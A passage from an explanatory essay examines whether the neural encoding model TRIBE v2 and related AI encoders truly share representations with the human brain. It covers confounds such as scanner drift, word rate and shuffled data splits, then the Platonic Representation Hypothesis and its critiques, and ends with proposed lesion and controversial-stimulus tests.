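| *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* | Vision, varying in generalisation | Human fMRI | Gain |
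| Linsley and colleagues | Vision, varying in accuracy | Monkey neurons | Gain up to about 70% accuracy, then decline |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Language, at 34 stages of training | Human language areas | Gain up to about 8 billion tokens, then plateau or decline |
| Oota and colleagues | Language, 1 to 14 billion weights | Human fMRI | Gain up to 3 billion weights, then plateau |
| *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* | Language, 7 to 14 billion weights | Human fMRI | No systematic gain |
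| *RABBiT* | Speech, 90 and 317 million weights | Human fMRI | Almost none |
| Waehner and colleagues | Vision and language, several sizes | Human fMRI | Little beyond the time-shifted control |

Greater capability improves a model's predictions of brain activity mainly among less capable models. A network that cannot yet recognise objects or follow grammar lacks information that the brain's response depends on, and it gains that information through training. Once models have these abilities, the evidence for further gains is mixed. Prediction accuracy declines most clearly for monkey neurons and levels off most clearly for human language areas.

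TRIBE v2's text encoder has three billion weights, which is about where the language plateau begins. That makes it a sensible choice, but it also makes TRIBE v2's success weak evidence about more capable systems. None of the language models in the table has more than 14 billion weights, so whether the plateau extends to frontier models is untested. The most direct test would be to retrain TRIBE v2's readout on the same scans with a series of encoders, from untrained networks to the strongest available, while keeping the number of features fixed.

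## Checks for simpler explanations of a high score

The embedding of a spoken sentence reflects its meaning and its number of words, and the embedding of a film scene reflects who is in it and how bright it is. Brain activity also follows such simple properties. Auditory areas respond more to louder sound, and language areas respond when someone starts to speak. A readout can therefore score highly by tracking loudness, word rate or brightness, even if the AI model and the brain represent the content quite differently.

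Suppose that word rate alone, the number of words per second, predicts a brain area's response with a correlation of 0.3, and a full encoding model reaches 0.4. Squaring these gives 9% and 16% of the variance, so word rate could account for more than half of what the full model explains. Someone who saw only the 0.4 might attribute all of it to the AI model's representations of language.

### Slow drifts and the 100-second window

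An fMRI signal changes slowly, so measurements a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever is on the screen. This is called temporal autocorrelation. The signal also drifts over several minutes, for example as the scanner warms up or the person's head settles. Suppose the recording from one brain area has a variance of 10, of which the response to the film contributes 1, the drift 1 and other noise 8. A prediction that follows only the drift would have a correlation of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with the recording, the same as a perfect prediction of the response to the film.

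d'Ascoli and colleagues ran into this problem with TRIBE v2. They explain that the model could use its 100-second window to exploit slow drifts, which would raise its score in brain areas that are otherwise hard to predict. The problem arose in datasets with strong drifts, such as Wen2017 (silent videos) and Lebel2023 (podcasts).

The paper does not explain how a model that receives only the stimulus could predict a drift in the scanner. The stimulus probably indicates how long the recording has been running. Near the start of a podcast, Llama's input contains few earlier words, and the window may include the silence before the first word. If the signal tends to drift in the same direction early in every session, the model can predict the drift from elapsed time alone.

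The researchers therefore removed the trend from the signal at every brain point. This lowered the scores, but they consider the lower scores a better guide to how well the model works in practice. The preprocessing for the Algonauts competition did not include this step, so drift may account for part of TRIBE v1's winning score.

### What unseen films and sparse sampling rule out

Autocorrelation, the similarity between responses close together in time, can also make a test too easy. If researchers hold out one second of a film and train on the seconds before and after it, the readout can predict the missing response by reproducing the responses on either side. d'Ascoli and colleagues avoided this by keeping the test films, stories and podcasts separate from the training material.

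The scores for the 25 training participants may still be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same held-out recordings to decide when to stop training. The fine-tuning test is harder to judge because the paper does not specify how they divided each person's recordings into halves. If they had alternated short segments, information from neighbouring moments could have leaked from one half to the other. If they had used different halves for different people, the model could have learned the response to a scene from one viewer and then predicted it in another. The paper's general rule against overlapping stimuli suggests that the researchers avoided both problems.

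Even when a model is tested on unseen films, a high score could come from simple features, such as loudness or whether someone is speaking. These features vary in new films too, so a readout that had learned only to follow loudness would work on almost any film.

The significance test checks whether a correlation could have arisen by chance. Two unrelated series that both change slowly can easily rise and fall together, so a standard test, which assumes independent measurements, will find too many significant correlations. An hour of recording at one measurement per second has 3,600 measurements, and a correlation passes the usual 5% threshold if it exceeds roughly 2/√3,600, or 0.03. D'Ascoli and colleagues kept only one measurement per minute, which leaves 60 and raises the threshold to about 0.26, so a correlation of 0.1 would no longer pass.

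This makes it unlikely that slow changes in the signal alone explain the widespread above-chance predictions, although a drift lasting many minutes would still link measurements a minute apart. But the test only checks whether a correlation is real, and it would be real even if the model predicted the auditory cortex from loudness.

### Predictions in fluid-filled cavities

d'Ascoli and colleagues describe a joint contribution of text and sound in the superior temporal lobe and in "parts of the ventricles", the fluid-filled cavities among TRIBE v2's predicted regions. They discuss it as part of how the brain combines the senses, without commenting on the lack of neurons.

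The finding comes from a coloured brain map. At each point, the amounts of red, green and blue represent the scores of three versions of TRIBE v2, trained only on text, only on sound and only on video, respectively. Yellow means that the text and sound versions scored higher there than the video version. Both scores could still be low, because the researchers normalised the colours' saturation to make the map easier to read. The map therefore does not show that the model predicts the ventricles accurately.

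The paper reports fairly uniform scores across the deeper regions. If this uniformity extends to the ventricles, the model predicts the signal in these fluid-filled spaces about as well as it predicts the signal in some regions that contain neurons.

Blurring is one plausible cause. The ventricles border the thalamus and the caudate nucleus, so a voxel at the edge mixes fluid with brain tissue. Ventricles also differ in size between people, so a point that the standard atlas labels as fluid may be tissue in some participants. A film may also change viewers' breathing, heart rate or head movements, all of which affect the scanner signal throughout the head. Both explanations are inferences, and neither clearly explains why text and sound do better than video.

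The researchers' preparation of the scans may not have removed such bodily signals. *fMRIPrep*, the NiPreps software used to prepare at least two of the four training datasets, identifies noise components but does not subtract them from the scans. According to the documentation of CPIP, a tool for processing brain scans, it is critical that researchers remove some of this noise themselves before analysis. The TRIBE v2 paper describes rescaling the scans and removing trends, but not removing this noise, although the teams that supplied already processed scans may have done so.

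The ventricles could serve as a control. If blurring from nearby tissue causes the scores there, they should fall towards the middle of the cavity. If breathing or heartbeat causes them, they should persist in the middle, and part of the score in other regions may have the same source. This matters most for the hippocampus and thalamus, where scores are already low.

### Sentence position and word rate in place of a language model

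The best-developed criticism of this kind concerns language models. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues used 43 models to predict three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, which was trained to predict the next word, did best. It accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset, and the team took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same recordings with much simpler predictors. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to more models and methods. A 2025 version of the second paper has the stronger title *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*.

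Schrimpf's team had shuffled the data before dividing them into training and test sets. In one dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, so the readout could be trained on the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage and tested on the third. To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no language. It gives sentences in the same passage similar lists of numbers and sentences in different passages unrelated ones. With shuffled data, this model predicted brain activity at least as well as GPT2-XL.

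When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the timing model's score fell to zero, as its design guarantees. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed well above zero. In the passage data, shuffling had also changed which of GPT2-XL's layers scored best, from the middle layers to the early and late ones.

Hadidi and colleagues then asked how much of GPT2-XL's success simple predictors could explain even in a fair test. They used this measure:

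Ω = [1 − (R²(both) − R²(simple)) / R²(GPT2-XL)] × 100%

R² is the share of variance that a model explains in new data. Suppose the simple predictors explain 8% of the variance, GPT2-XL explains 10%, and the two together explain 12%. GPT2-XL then adds 4 percentage points to what the simple predictors explain, which is 40% of the 10 points it explains alone. The simple predictors account for the other 60%.

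The main simple predictors were word rate and position within the passage, sentence or story. For the passages, the researchers added GloVe, a set of word embeddings that gives each word the same numbers in every context.

| Recordings | People | Stimuli | Share explained by timing model (shuffled data) | Share explained by simple predictors (fair test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 (fMRI) | 10 | Written passages | Over 80% | Over 85%, including GloVe |
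| Fedorenko2016 (electrodes) | 5 | 52 written sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Blank2014 (fMRI) | 5 | Eight spoken stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The results were similar for three other language models, including Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a version of TRIBE v2's text encoder further trained to follow instructions.

These results show that a high score on these recordings is poor evidence for the more sophisticated abilities of a language model, such as using context. They do not show that the brain responses are trivial. GloVe captures a good deal of word meaning, so a score that GloVe can explain is not just an artefact of timing. In the electrode recordings, activity builds up over a sentence as the reader puts its meaning together, and position in the sentence correlates with that build-up. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that the percentage for Blank2014 is unstable because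 GPT2-XL explained so little variance in that dataset.

### Why an untrained network can predict the brain

Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that language models with random weights predicted brain activity surprisingly well. They suggested that the transformer design itself might make a model's computations more brain-like.

Feghhi and colleagues found a more ordinary reason, which is that an untrained network encodes sentence length and position without having learned any language. A standard operation inside GPT2-XL turns numbers that average zero into numbers with a positive average, so when the researchers summed the embeddings of all the words in a sentence, longer sentences produced larger totals. GPT2-XL also adds a fixed list of numbers for each position in the text, and even random lists give sentences at the same position similar embeddings.

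In each dataset in the 2026 paper, word rate and position accounted for more than 98% of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained. Adding the untrained network to these predictors did not significantly improve prediction at any voxel or electrode.

Trained models scored higher than untrained ones in other studies, such as Caucheteux and King's and the DINOv3 experiments. But the untrained models still scored at least a third as high as the trained ones, which is large enough to matter when interpreting a model that has no such comparison.

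### Replies and newer controls

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who works with recordings of people listening to stories, reviewed the 2025 version in *Open reviews* (2025). He calls the criticism of shuffled data "unequivocally correct" but worries that readers will apply it to the whole field. In a spot check, he found that many well-known studies, including Caucheteux and King's, had kept neighbouring moments together. The published paper supports him, reporting that only one of 28 studies that used other recordings had shuffled them.

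Nastase also describes the three datasets as unusual because they are small and two use short written texts. The analysis covered only brain areas chosen for responding strongly to sentences, where activity may be uniformly high and vary little with meaning. He argues that a general claim would need larger datasets recorded with natural stories, such as Lebel2023 and Narratives (which he helped create). Hadidi and colleagues accept most of these limits and confine their conclusions to the three datasets. The dispute is therefore mostly about how far the result extends to other datasets, including the two Nastase names, which TRIBE v2 uses.

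*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied stricter controls to three other sets of recordings, made with electrodes or magnetic sensors. To pass, a language model's features had to predict brain activity better than basic nuisance features and the best of several controls. The controls included random features that change as slowly as the model's features, and the model's features shifted in time. None of the 414 comparisons passed.

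That is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation before any control, so the language models mostly failed to predict these recordings, and the result provides little evidence about cases where the score is high. The controls also included the model's own features with the layers mixed up. These still contain plenty of linguistic information, so scoring below that control does not show that timing or word rate explains the score.

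*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) suggests that language models' scores for predicting brain activity may mainly reflect stable correspondences in word meaning. The models predicted activity in a broad set of brain areas while people listened to stories in Mandarin, English or French. How well each layer predicted this activity was not related to how predictable the words were or how much the layer compressed its input.

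*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* offers evidence that brain scores depend on more than word rate and position. After fine-tuning made models worse at predicting the brain, they also did worse on language tests, especially tests of meaning and grammar. If brain scores depended only on word rate and position, removing the information used to predict the brain should have done little harm to those abilities. But the fine-tuning may have damaged them as a side effect.

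### Which simple explanations remain open for TRIBE v2

The criticism of shuffled data does not apply to TRIBE v2's main tests. Word rate could still help explain a high score, because TRIBE v2's summed text embeddings would encode it even if Llama had random weights.

Position in the story may also contribute to a high score. Hadidi and colleagues cite work by Richard Antonello and colleagues, who found brain signals tied to position in the first 100 seconds of stories and left those seconds out of their tests. The TRIBE v2 paper mentions no such exclusion, and removing a trend may not fully correct for position. If the signal rises steadily for the first 100 seconds of a ten-minute story and then stays level, subtracting the best-fitting straight line removes only about a third of the variance from this rise. Averaging over listeners would not remove the rest, because everyone hears the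 opening at the same point in the scan.

The paper reports no baseline made of simple features. Its linear baseline uses the same embeddings as the full model, so both have the same simple information. *Open reviews* points out that many fMRI studies since 2016 have included word rate and speech sounds as separate predictors. For TRIBE v2, researchers could build such a baseline by training the same transformer on loudness, brightness, movement, cuts, word rate and time since the start. Using the same transformer matters because a nonlinear readout may predict brain activity from simple features better than a weighted sum can.

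The paper also does not report results with untrained encoders. Versions of V-JEPA 2, Wav2Vec-BERT and Llama with random weights would preserve much of the timing and some of the basic structure of the input, but would contain nothing learned from other films or texts. The difference between their score and that of the trained encoders would show how much the training contributes.

Word rate, loudness and position in a story can't explain all of TRIBE v2's results, though. In the simulated experiments, it distinguished faces from places in silent pictures that each appeared for one second. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* adds a more direct control, which randomly reassigned the artificial brain responses among the photographs. This kept the responses realistic but broke their link to the pictures. Decoders trained with the correctly matched responses performed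 better in all four comparisons. The predictions therefore contain information about particular images, although some of it could be as simple as brightness or texture.

The predicted brain maps may also contain nothing beyond a reworked copy of the video embeddings. In *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, Rodrigues (2026) tested this by using each to predict how well people remember short videos. Rodrigues originally hypothesized that the brain maps would do better on the Memento10k videos, but they did worse, with a rank correlation with memorability of 0.544, against 0.594 for the embeddings. On a second collection, VideoMem, the brain maps did better, with 0.415 against 0.368. Compressing the embeddings did not reproduce this advantage.

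The comparison may not be quite fair. Rodrigues used embeddings with 1,024 numbers, fewer than TRIBE v2's video encoder produces, so they may come from a smaller version of V-JEPA 2. In that case, the brain maps were made with a better encoder. Memorability is also a different target from brain activity, so the result cannot replace the missing baselines.

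## The theoretical argument from prediction to similarity

Suppose that the missing baselines came out in TRIBE v2's favour, and loudness, brightness and word rate turned out to explain little of its score. The score would still need interpreting. Many readers take it as a sign that AI models represent the world as brains do, by an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. The embeddings of V-JEPA 2, Wav2Vec-BERT and Llama predict how people's brains respond to films and stories.
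2. The three encoders learned without any brain data, so they can't have copied the brain.
3. The encoders and the brain must therefore have converged on similar representations.

d'Ascoli and colleagues use the same ideas in the opposite order, offering convergence as the reason that prediction works. Here, successful prediction is the evidence for convergence.

### What the premises support

The tests on new films and new people establish the first premise as a claim about shared information, and the near-linear Algonauts entry largely extends it to linear predictability. If "similar representations" in the conclusion means that the models and the brain share linearly readable information, the conclusion follows but adds little to the premise. It does not follow if the phrase means shared geometry or computation, because "similar" then changes meaning partway through the argument.

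The second premise is true of brain scans, but human brains produced much of what the encoders learned from. People wrote Llama's training text, so it reflects what people notice, what they find worth saying and how they order it. Part of the match between Llama and the brain may come from Llama imitating human writing. This is less of a concern for V-JEPA 2, because objects fall the same way whoever films them, though people still chose what to film.

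Brain data can also influence the choice of model. Brain-Score, a platform described in The Transmitter's *Trading places*, ranks AI models by how well they predict neural recordings. A researcher who picks an encoder from such a ranking is relying on brain data, even if the encoder was never trained on any.

The conclusion also leaves out a simpler explanation, which is that the encoder and the brain are both responding to the same film. Two systems with the same input will share information about it even if they process it in unrelated ways. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) gives the example of a language model that receives only text but predicts activity in the auditory cortex, because its embeddings reflect the number of letters in a word. Words with more letters generally take longer to say, so letter count correlates with spoken duration even though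 the model has no representation of sound.

### When the readout does the computing

A nonlinear readout makes it harder to tell what the embedding contributes. In the earlier example, the embedding holds two numbers, a and b, and the brain area responds only when they are equal. Here, a and b are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the response is +1 for equal numbers and −1 for unequal ones, it is their product, a × b. No weighted sum of a and b can predict this product, so a linear readout scores 0.

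A nonlinear readout can use the identity

a × b = (|a + b| − |a − b|) / 2

and score 1. A small neural network can compute this easily. The embedding never represented the product, though. It supplied the ingredients, and the readout carried out the step that makes the brain area's response distinctive.

If the embedding also contains a third number, equal to a × b, it represents the product explicitly and a linear readout scores 1. The nonlinear readout scores 1 with or without the third number, so we can't tell from its score which embedding is more like the brain area. In general, the more a readout can compute, the less we can learn about the encoder from its score.

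This objection has limits. TRIBE v2's readout was trained on about 450 hours of scans and then had to work on unfamiliar material, so it could not rely on an arbitrary lookup table. Its success shows that a readout can learn to extract the information from a realistic amount of data, which shared information alone does not guarantee. The full model beat its linear baseline on every dataset, so some of what it predicts may be like the product in the example, but the success of nearly linear models elsewhere suggests that most of it is not.

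### One dimension in a thousand

In the earlier example of brightness and faces, a linear readout predicted a brain area perfectly even though the geometries differed. This is possible even when the difference is extreme. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 independent numbers that all vary equally from clip to clip, and the brain's response is just one of them. A linear readout predicts the response perfectly by giving that number a weight of 1 and the other 999 a weight of 0.

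The geometries can be compared by computing the squared distance between the two clips in each of many pairs, once in the embedding and once in the brain. The squared distance in the embedding is a sum of 1,000 independent terms, and the squared distance in the brain is just one of those terms. The two sets of distances therefore correlate at only 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. Two clips with identical brain responses may be far apart in the embedding.

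If the brain's response consists of k of the 1,000 numbers, the correlation between squared distances is √(k/1,000):

| Numbers the brain shares with the embedding | Score when predicting the brain | Correlation between squared distances | Share of the embedding's variance that the brain predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

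The last column suggests also running the prediction in reverse, from the brain to the embedding, as a check. If this works much less well, the embedding may contain a lot of information that the brain area does not represent. With fMRI, the two scores need to be compared carefully, because noise in the scans lowers the reverse score more than the forward score.

A related problem is that the linear score does not identify the embedding, in the statistical sense: many different embeddings get the same score. Multiplying one of an embedding's numbers by 100 changes the geometry drastically, but the readout can divide that number's weight by 100 and make the same predictions. The readout can also make the same predictions if two numbers, u and v, are replaced with their sum and difference, because any weighted sum of u and v is also a weighted sum of u + v and u − v. A penalty on large weights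 makes the scores differ slightly, but for reasons unrelated to the brain.

### The case for convergence

None of this shows that the geometries differ. There may be independent reasons to expect brains and AI models to arrive at the same representations, and if they do, we would expect good prediction.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is the best-known statement of such reasons. It proposes that as AI models improve, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Huh and colleagues describe three pressures towards this convergence. The first is having to do more tasks. A network that only has to tell cats from cars could use fur, wheels or the background, but far fewer representations would also let it name breeds, judge distances and predict the next frame. The second is size, because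 larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution. The third is that deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

Huh and colleagues suggest that the brain and neural networks face similar demands, since evolution shaped vision for tasks that engineers also train networks to do, such as separating objects from their background.

They also work out what the shared representation might be in an idealised world. Their model learner is contrastive, meaning that it learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. For such a learner, the ideal embedding is one in which the dot product of two observations (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) equals their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

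PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

P(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur close together. Suppose a beach appears in 10% of scenes, waves in 10%, and both in 5%. If beaches and waves were unrelated, both would appear in 1% of scenes. Their PMI is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6, and for unrelated things it would be 0.

Suppose one learner sees only pictures and another reads only words. If every event has exactly one picture and one word, any two pictures occur together as often as the corresponding words. Both learners then arrive at the same dot products up to a constant, which cancels in the distances between representations. Under these assumptions, their representations have the same geometry, which is a much stronger similarity than linear prediction could establish.

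Huh and colleagues give a real example using colour. They built one map of colours from how often the colours occur together in images and another from language models. Both maps roughly matched the layout of human colour perception.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to satisfy. A picture and a sentence rarely contain the same information. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a written account of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one. In their tests, language models aligned better with vision models when captions were longer and more detailed, which fits the idea that missing information limits convergence. A brain also receives signals from touch, smell, hunger and its own movements that TRIBE v2's encoders did not receive. The proof covers only contrastive learners. Llama learned by predicting the next word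 and V-JEPA 2 by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a video, so the proof is at most an analogy for them.

### Tests of the Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from comparing AI models with one another. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models, although in most cases neither kind had trained on the other's data.

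Huh and colleagues measured alignment by nearest neighbours. For each captioned image, they listed the images that the vision model placed closest to it and the captions that the language model placed closest to its caption, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The highest score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1. With lists of ten, that is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance among the roughly 1,000 pairs that this kind of test uses. Most neighbours still differ, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a genuine difference.

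*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence is a by-product of model size. Several popular measures compare all the similarities between stimuli in one model with all those in another. When the number of stimuli is limited, these measures give a positive score even to unrelated embeddings, and the score grows with the number of dimensions in the embeddings. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, which makes a high score by chance more likely than in a single comparison.

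To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption belonged to which image, recomputed the final score each time, and took the level that only 5% of shuffles exceeded as the new zero. If that level is τ and the raw score is s, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for instance, becomes 0.2.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before correction, scores on a standard global measure (linear centred kernel alignment) had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Further tests showed that models agreed increasingly on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they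 are.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are near which others. In the earlier example of a face, a dog and a street, two systems could both place the dog nearest to the face but differ on every distance. This is a form of similarity, but a much weaker one than a shared geometry. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that performance is linked to similarity only on the nearest-neighbour measure.

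All of these comparisons are between AI models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* extends the hypothesis to brains by treating brain activity, like images and text, as a view of the same reality. If brains are already close to the shared representation, whatever moves AI models towards it should also move them towards brains. The evidence on model size and training only partly supports this, because brain scores stop rising reliably once models have basic competence. Waehner and colleagues compared neighbours in AI models and brain scans, which is closer to Gröger's test, and found that the effect of size mostly disappeared once they accounted for gradual change over time.

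*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues define reality as a probability distribution over events, and the paper argues that representations can't converge to a distribution because a distribution isn't a representation. This objection is partly about wording, since representations could instead be said to converge on the same description of the distribution. But a distribution can be described in many ways, and the hypothesis has to specify which description models are approaching. Huh and colleagues present the PMI result only as one candidate.

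*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an older difficulty in philosophy. Suppose one number in an embedding is high for faces and also for round clocks. It could represent faces, or it could represent "faces or round clocks". In films where clocks are rare, the number will correlate almost perfectly with a face-selective brain area in either case. More data of the same kind won't show which it represents, and the paper concludes that measures based on correlation cannot determine what a representation is about. It suggests looking at the tasks a system uses the representation for.

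### Whether scores identify the right model

Neuroscientists don't know the brain's true design, so they can only check whether their methods identify the right design by testing them on artificial networks. In 2023 Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung, who later co-wrote the Platonic paper, put a network of known design in the brain's place and tested whether two common comparison methods, linear encoding models and centred kernel alignment, would identify it. The results varied a lot and depended on factors unrelated to the design, such as which images they used. The scores were also of limited use for identifying broader features of a network's architecture.

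The recordings in this experiment came from an artificial network, so they had none of the problems of fMRI. If scores are unreliable even under these easier conditions, a good score on brain scans is weak evidence about how the brain computes. The scores can still be used to rule out models that predict badly.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). They argued that good predictions on collections of photographs don't show which features produce those predictions, and that deep networks explain almost none of the findings of psychological research on vision. They were concerned, for example, that networks often classify objects by texture where people rely on shape.

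Such a difference could go unnoticed. For example, a brain area might respond +1 to animal shapes and −1 to other shapes, while a network responds +1 to animal textures and −1 to other textures, with both values equally common. If shape and texture agree in 90% of ordinary photographs, the two responses correlate at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even though the brain area and the network respond to different things. In an experiment that combines shapes and textures at random, so that half the animal shapes have the texture of a teapot or a car, the correlation drops to 0.

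The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with replies from other researchers. Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about the brain, not a single hypothesis. On this view, a network's failure on a psychological experiment is evidence against that network, and researchers should respond by building a better one. James DiCarlo and colleagues argued that a scientific understanding of vision requires both models that accept any image as input and a common scheme for evaluating them. That scheme could include psychological findings.

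In their response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that deep networks will have an important role in modelling vision, but disagreed about what models are for and how to judge the resemblance between networks and people. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because both sides want to test models in controlled experiments and would accept a failure as informative. They still disagree about how much credit a model deserves for prediction before it has passed such experiments.

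TRIBE v2 reproduced the contrast between faces and places but not the map of visual position. That failure is more informative about the limits of its similarity to the brain than its scores on films are.

In 2025, Jenelle Feather and colleagues proposed a standard for success called the NeuroAI Turing test. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if people can't tell its behaviour from a person's. The NeuroAI version also requires the machine's internal representations to differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's differ from another's. This is a natural place to set the standard, since no one would require a model to resemble a person's brain more closely than other people's brains do.

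Whether a model passes the test depends on the measure. *Only Brains Align with Brains* found that, when measured by linear prediction, some vision models already match a person's visual cortex at least as well as other people's brains do. TRIBE v2 predicted the group response better than most individual scans did, but this does not count as passing, because noise made those scans worse predictors. The test concerns only representations, so a system could pass it and still arrive at those representations through different steps than the brain does.

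### Prediction, explanation and the body

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in foundation models of the brain. It lists Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink among those that released or began building such models in 2026. On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help to explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body.

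*Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* reports that Mineault has elsewhere proposed building digital twins and foundation models of the brain to simulate experiments and generate hypotheses. A model could be useful for this without computing as the brain does. Researchers could test a thousand stimuli on it, then scan people while presenting the ten most interesting. But they would need to know where the model's predictions hold, and they can't learn that from a good average score on films. A laboratory that used TRIBE v2 to plan a study of peripheral vision, for example, would be badly misled.

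Brunton has argued for including the body, and The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* sets out that case at length. In one example, a dead trout in a current undulates and surges upstream towards a rock, pushed by the eddies that the rock sheds. A network trained to control a swimming fish might produce the same movement through elaborate calculation, even though a real fish's body can produce some of it without the brain's control. Matching the behaviour would then reveal little about what the brain does.

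The essay also criticises models in which information flows only from the senses inwards. Most inputs to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex, do not come from the eye, and many carry feedback from the cortex. TRIBE v2 processes the film as a fixed input, and its encoders have no way to shift gaze, look away or act on that input.

TRIBE v2's lack of a body matters less than its lack of feedback, because the participants lay still in a scanner and watched or listened, so the model leaves out little movement except eye movement. The essay grants that studying parts of the nervous system in isolation has value. But it regards coordinating movement as the ultimate point of brain function, so the lack of a body is a much more serious objection to treating such a model as a model of the brain in general.

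The worry that a model can predict without explaining is old. For centuries, astronomers predicted the planets' movements with epicycles, circles that move along other circles, which had no physical counterpart. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares this with a transformer that was trained on simulated orbits and learned to predict planets' movements but not the laws behind them. Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported such an experiment in 2025. When they trained their orbit model further to output the force on each planet, the formula that best described its answers was not Newton's law, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

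The orbit model learned shortcuts that worked for its task. TRIBE v2's readout may have learned similar shortcuts for brain responses, and its encoders may have learned them for films and text. But epicycles were useful too, and they made detailed predictions that later astronomers could try to explain.

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that "You can't explain one black box with another black box". She thinks AI models probably don't process information just as brains do, but probably have something in common with them. But researchers can read every number in an AI model, change any of them and run the same film again, which they can't do with a person.

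### Tests that would bear on shared computation

That access lets researchers intervene. Toneva argues for treating AI models as model organisms, which researchers perturb to find out what produces a match with the brain. For example, they can fine-tune a language model to predict brain activity badly and then check which language skills get worse. This experiment changes only the AI model, whereas a test of shared computation would also make a similar change in a brain.

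Faces would be a good first test case. Damage around the fusiform face area can leave people unable to recognise faces while they still recognise most other objects. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a weak current through this area in a patient with electrodes implanted for medical reasons, and the patient saw the doctor's face distort. Researchers could find the components of V-JEPA 2 that contribute most to TRIBE v2's predictions for the face area, switch them off, and test what the encoder can still recognise. If it could no longer recognise faces but still recognised cars and chairs, those components would play a role in the encoder similar to the face area's role in the brain. If its recognition of everything worsened equally, or did not worsen at all, the good prediction would have come from components that merely correlate with faces.

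Researchers can also look for stimuli that an AI model treats as the same but people do not. In 2023 Feather and colleagues generated images and sounds that produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image or sound did. When they matched late layers, people often could not recognise the result. A network that responds in nearly the same way to a picture of a dog and to apparent noise discards different information than the human visual system does. An encoding score on natural photographs would not reveal this difference, because such noise doesn't occur in them.

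Another approach is to test models on stimuli about which they disagree, which Kriegeskorte discusses in the Zuckerman Institute interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). Two models that make almost the same predictions for ordinary films will get almost the same score, however many hours of film researchers add. In 2020 Golan, Prashant Raju and Kriegeskorte instead generated images that one network confidently classified as, say, a 3 and another as a 7, and asked people what they saw. Because people's answers can't match both networks, each image is evidence against at least one of them.

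Researchers could do the same with brain responses. They would train TRIBE v2's readout on two different video encoders, search for short clips where the two versions predict clearly different brain maps, and scan people watching those clips. If one version consistently predicted the scans better, that would be stronger evidence in its favor than a slightly higher average score on *Friends*. If both versions failed, the scans would show where the brain differs from them.

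Even this would mainly test which distinctions the systems make. To compare the order of their steps, researchers would need recordings with millisecond timing, from electrodes or magnetoencephalography. They could check, for example, whether the brain takes longer to represent a partly hidden object than a fully visible one. A delay would suggest that the brain needs extra rounds of processing for partly hidden objects, possibly with feedback, whereas V-JEPA 2 passes every picture through the same fixed series of layers.

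## From predicting brain responses to AI that understands people

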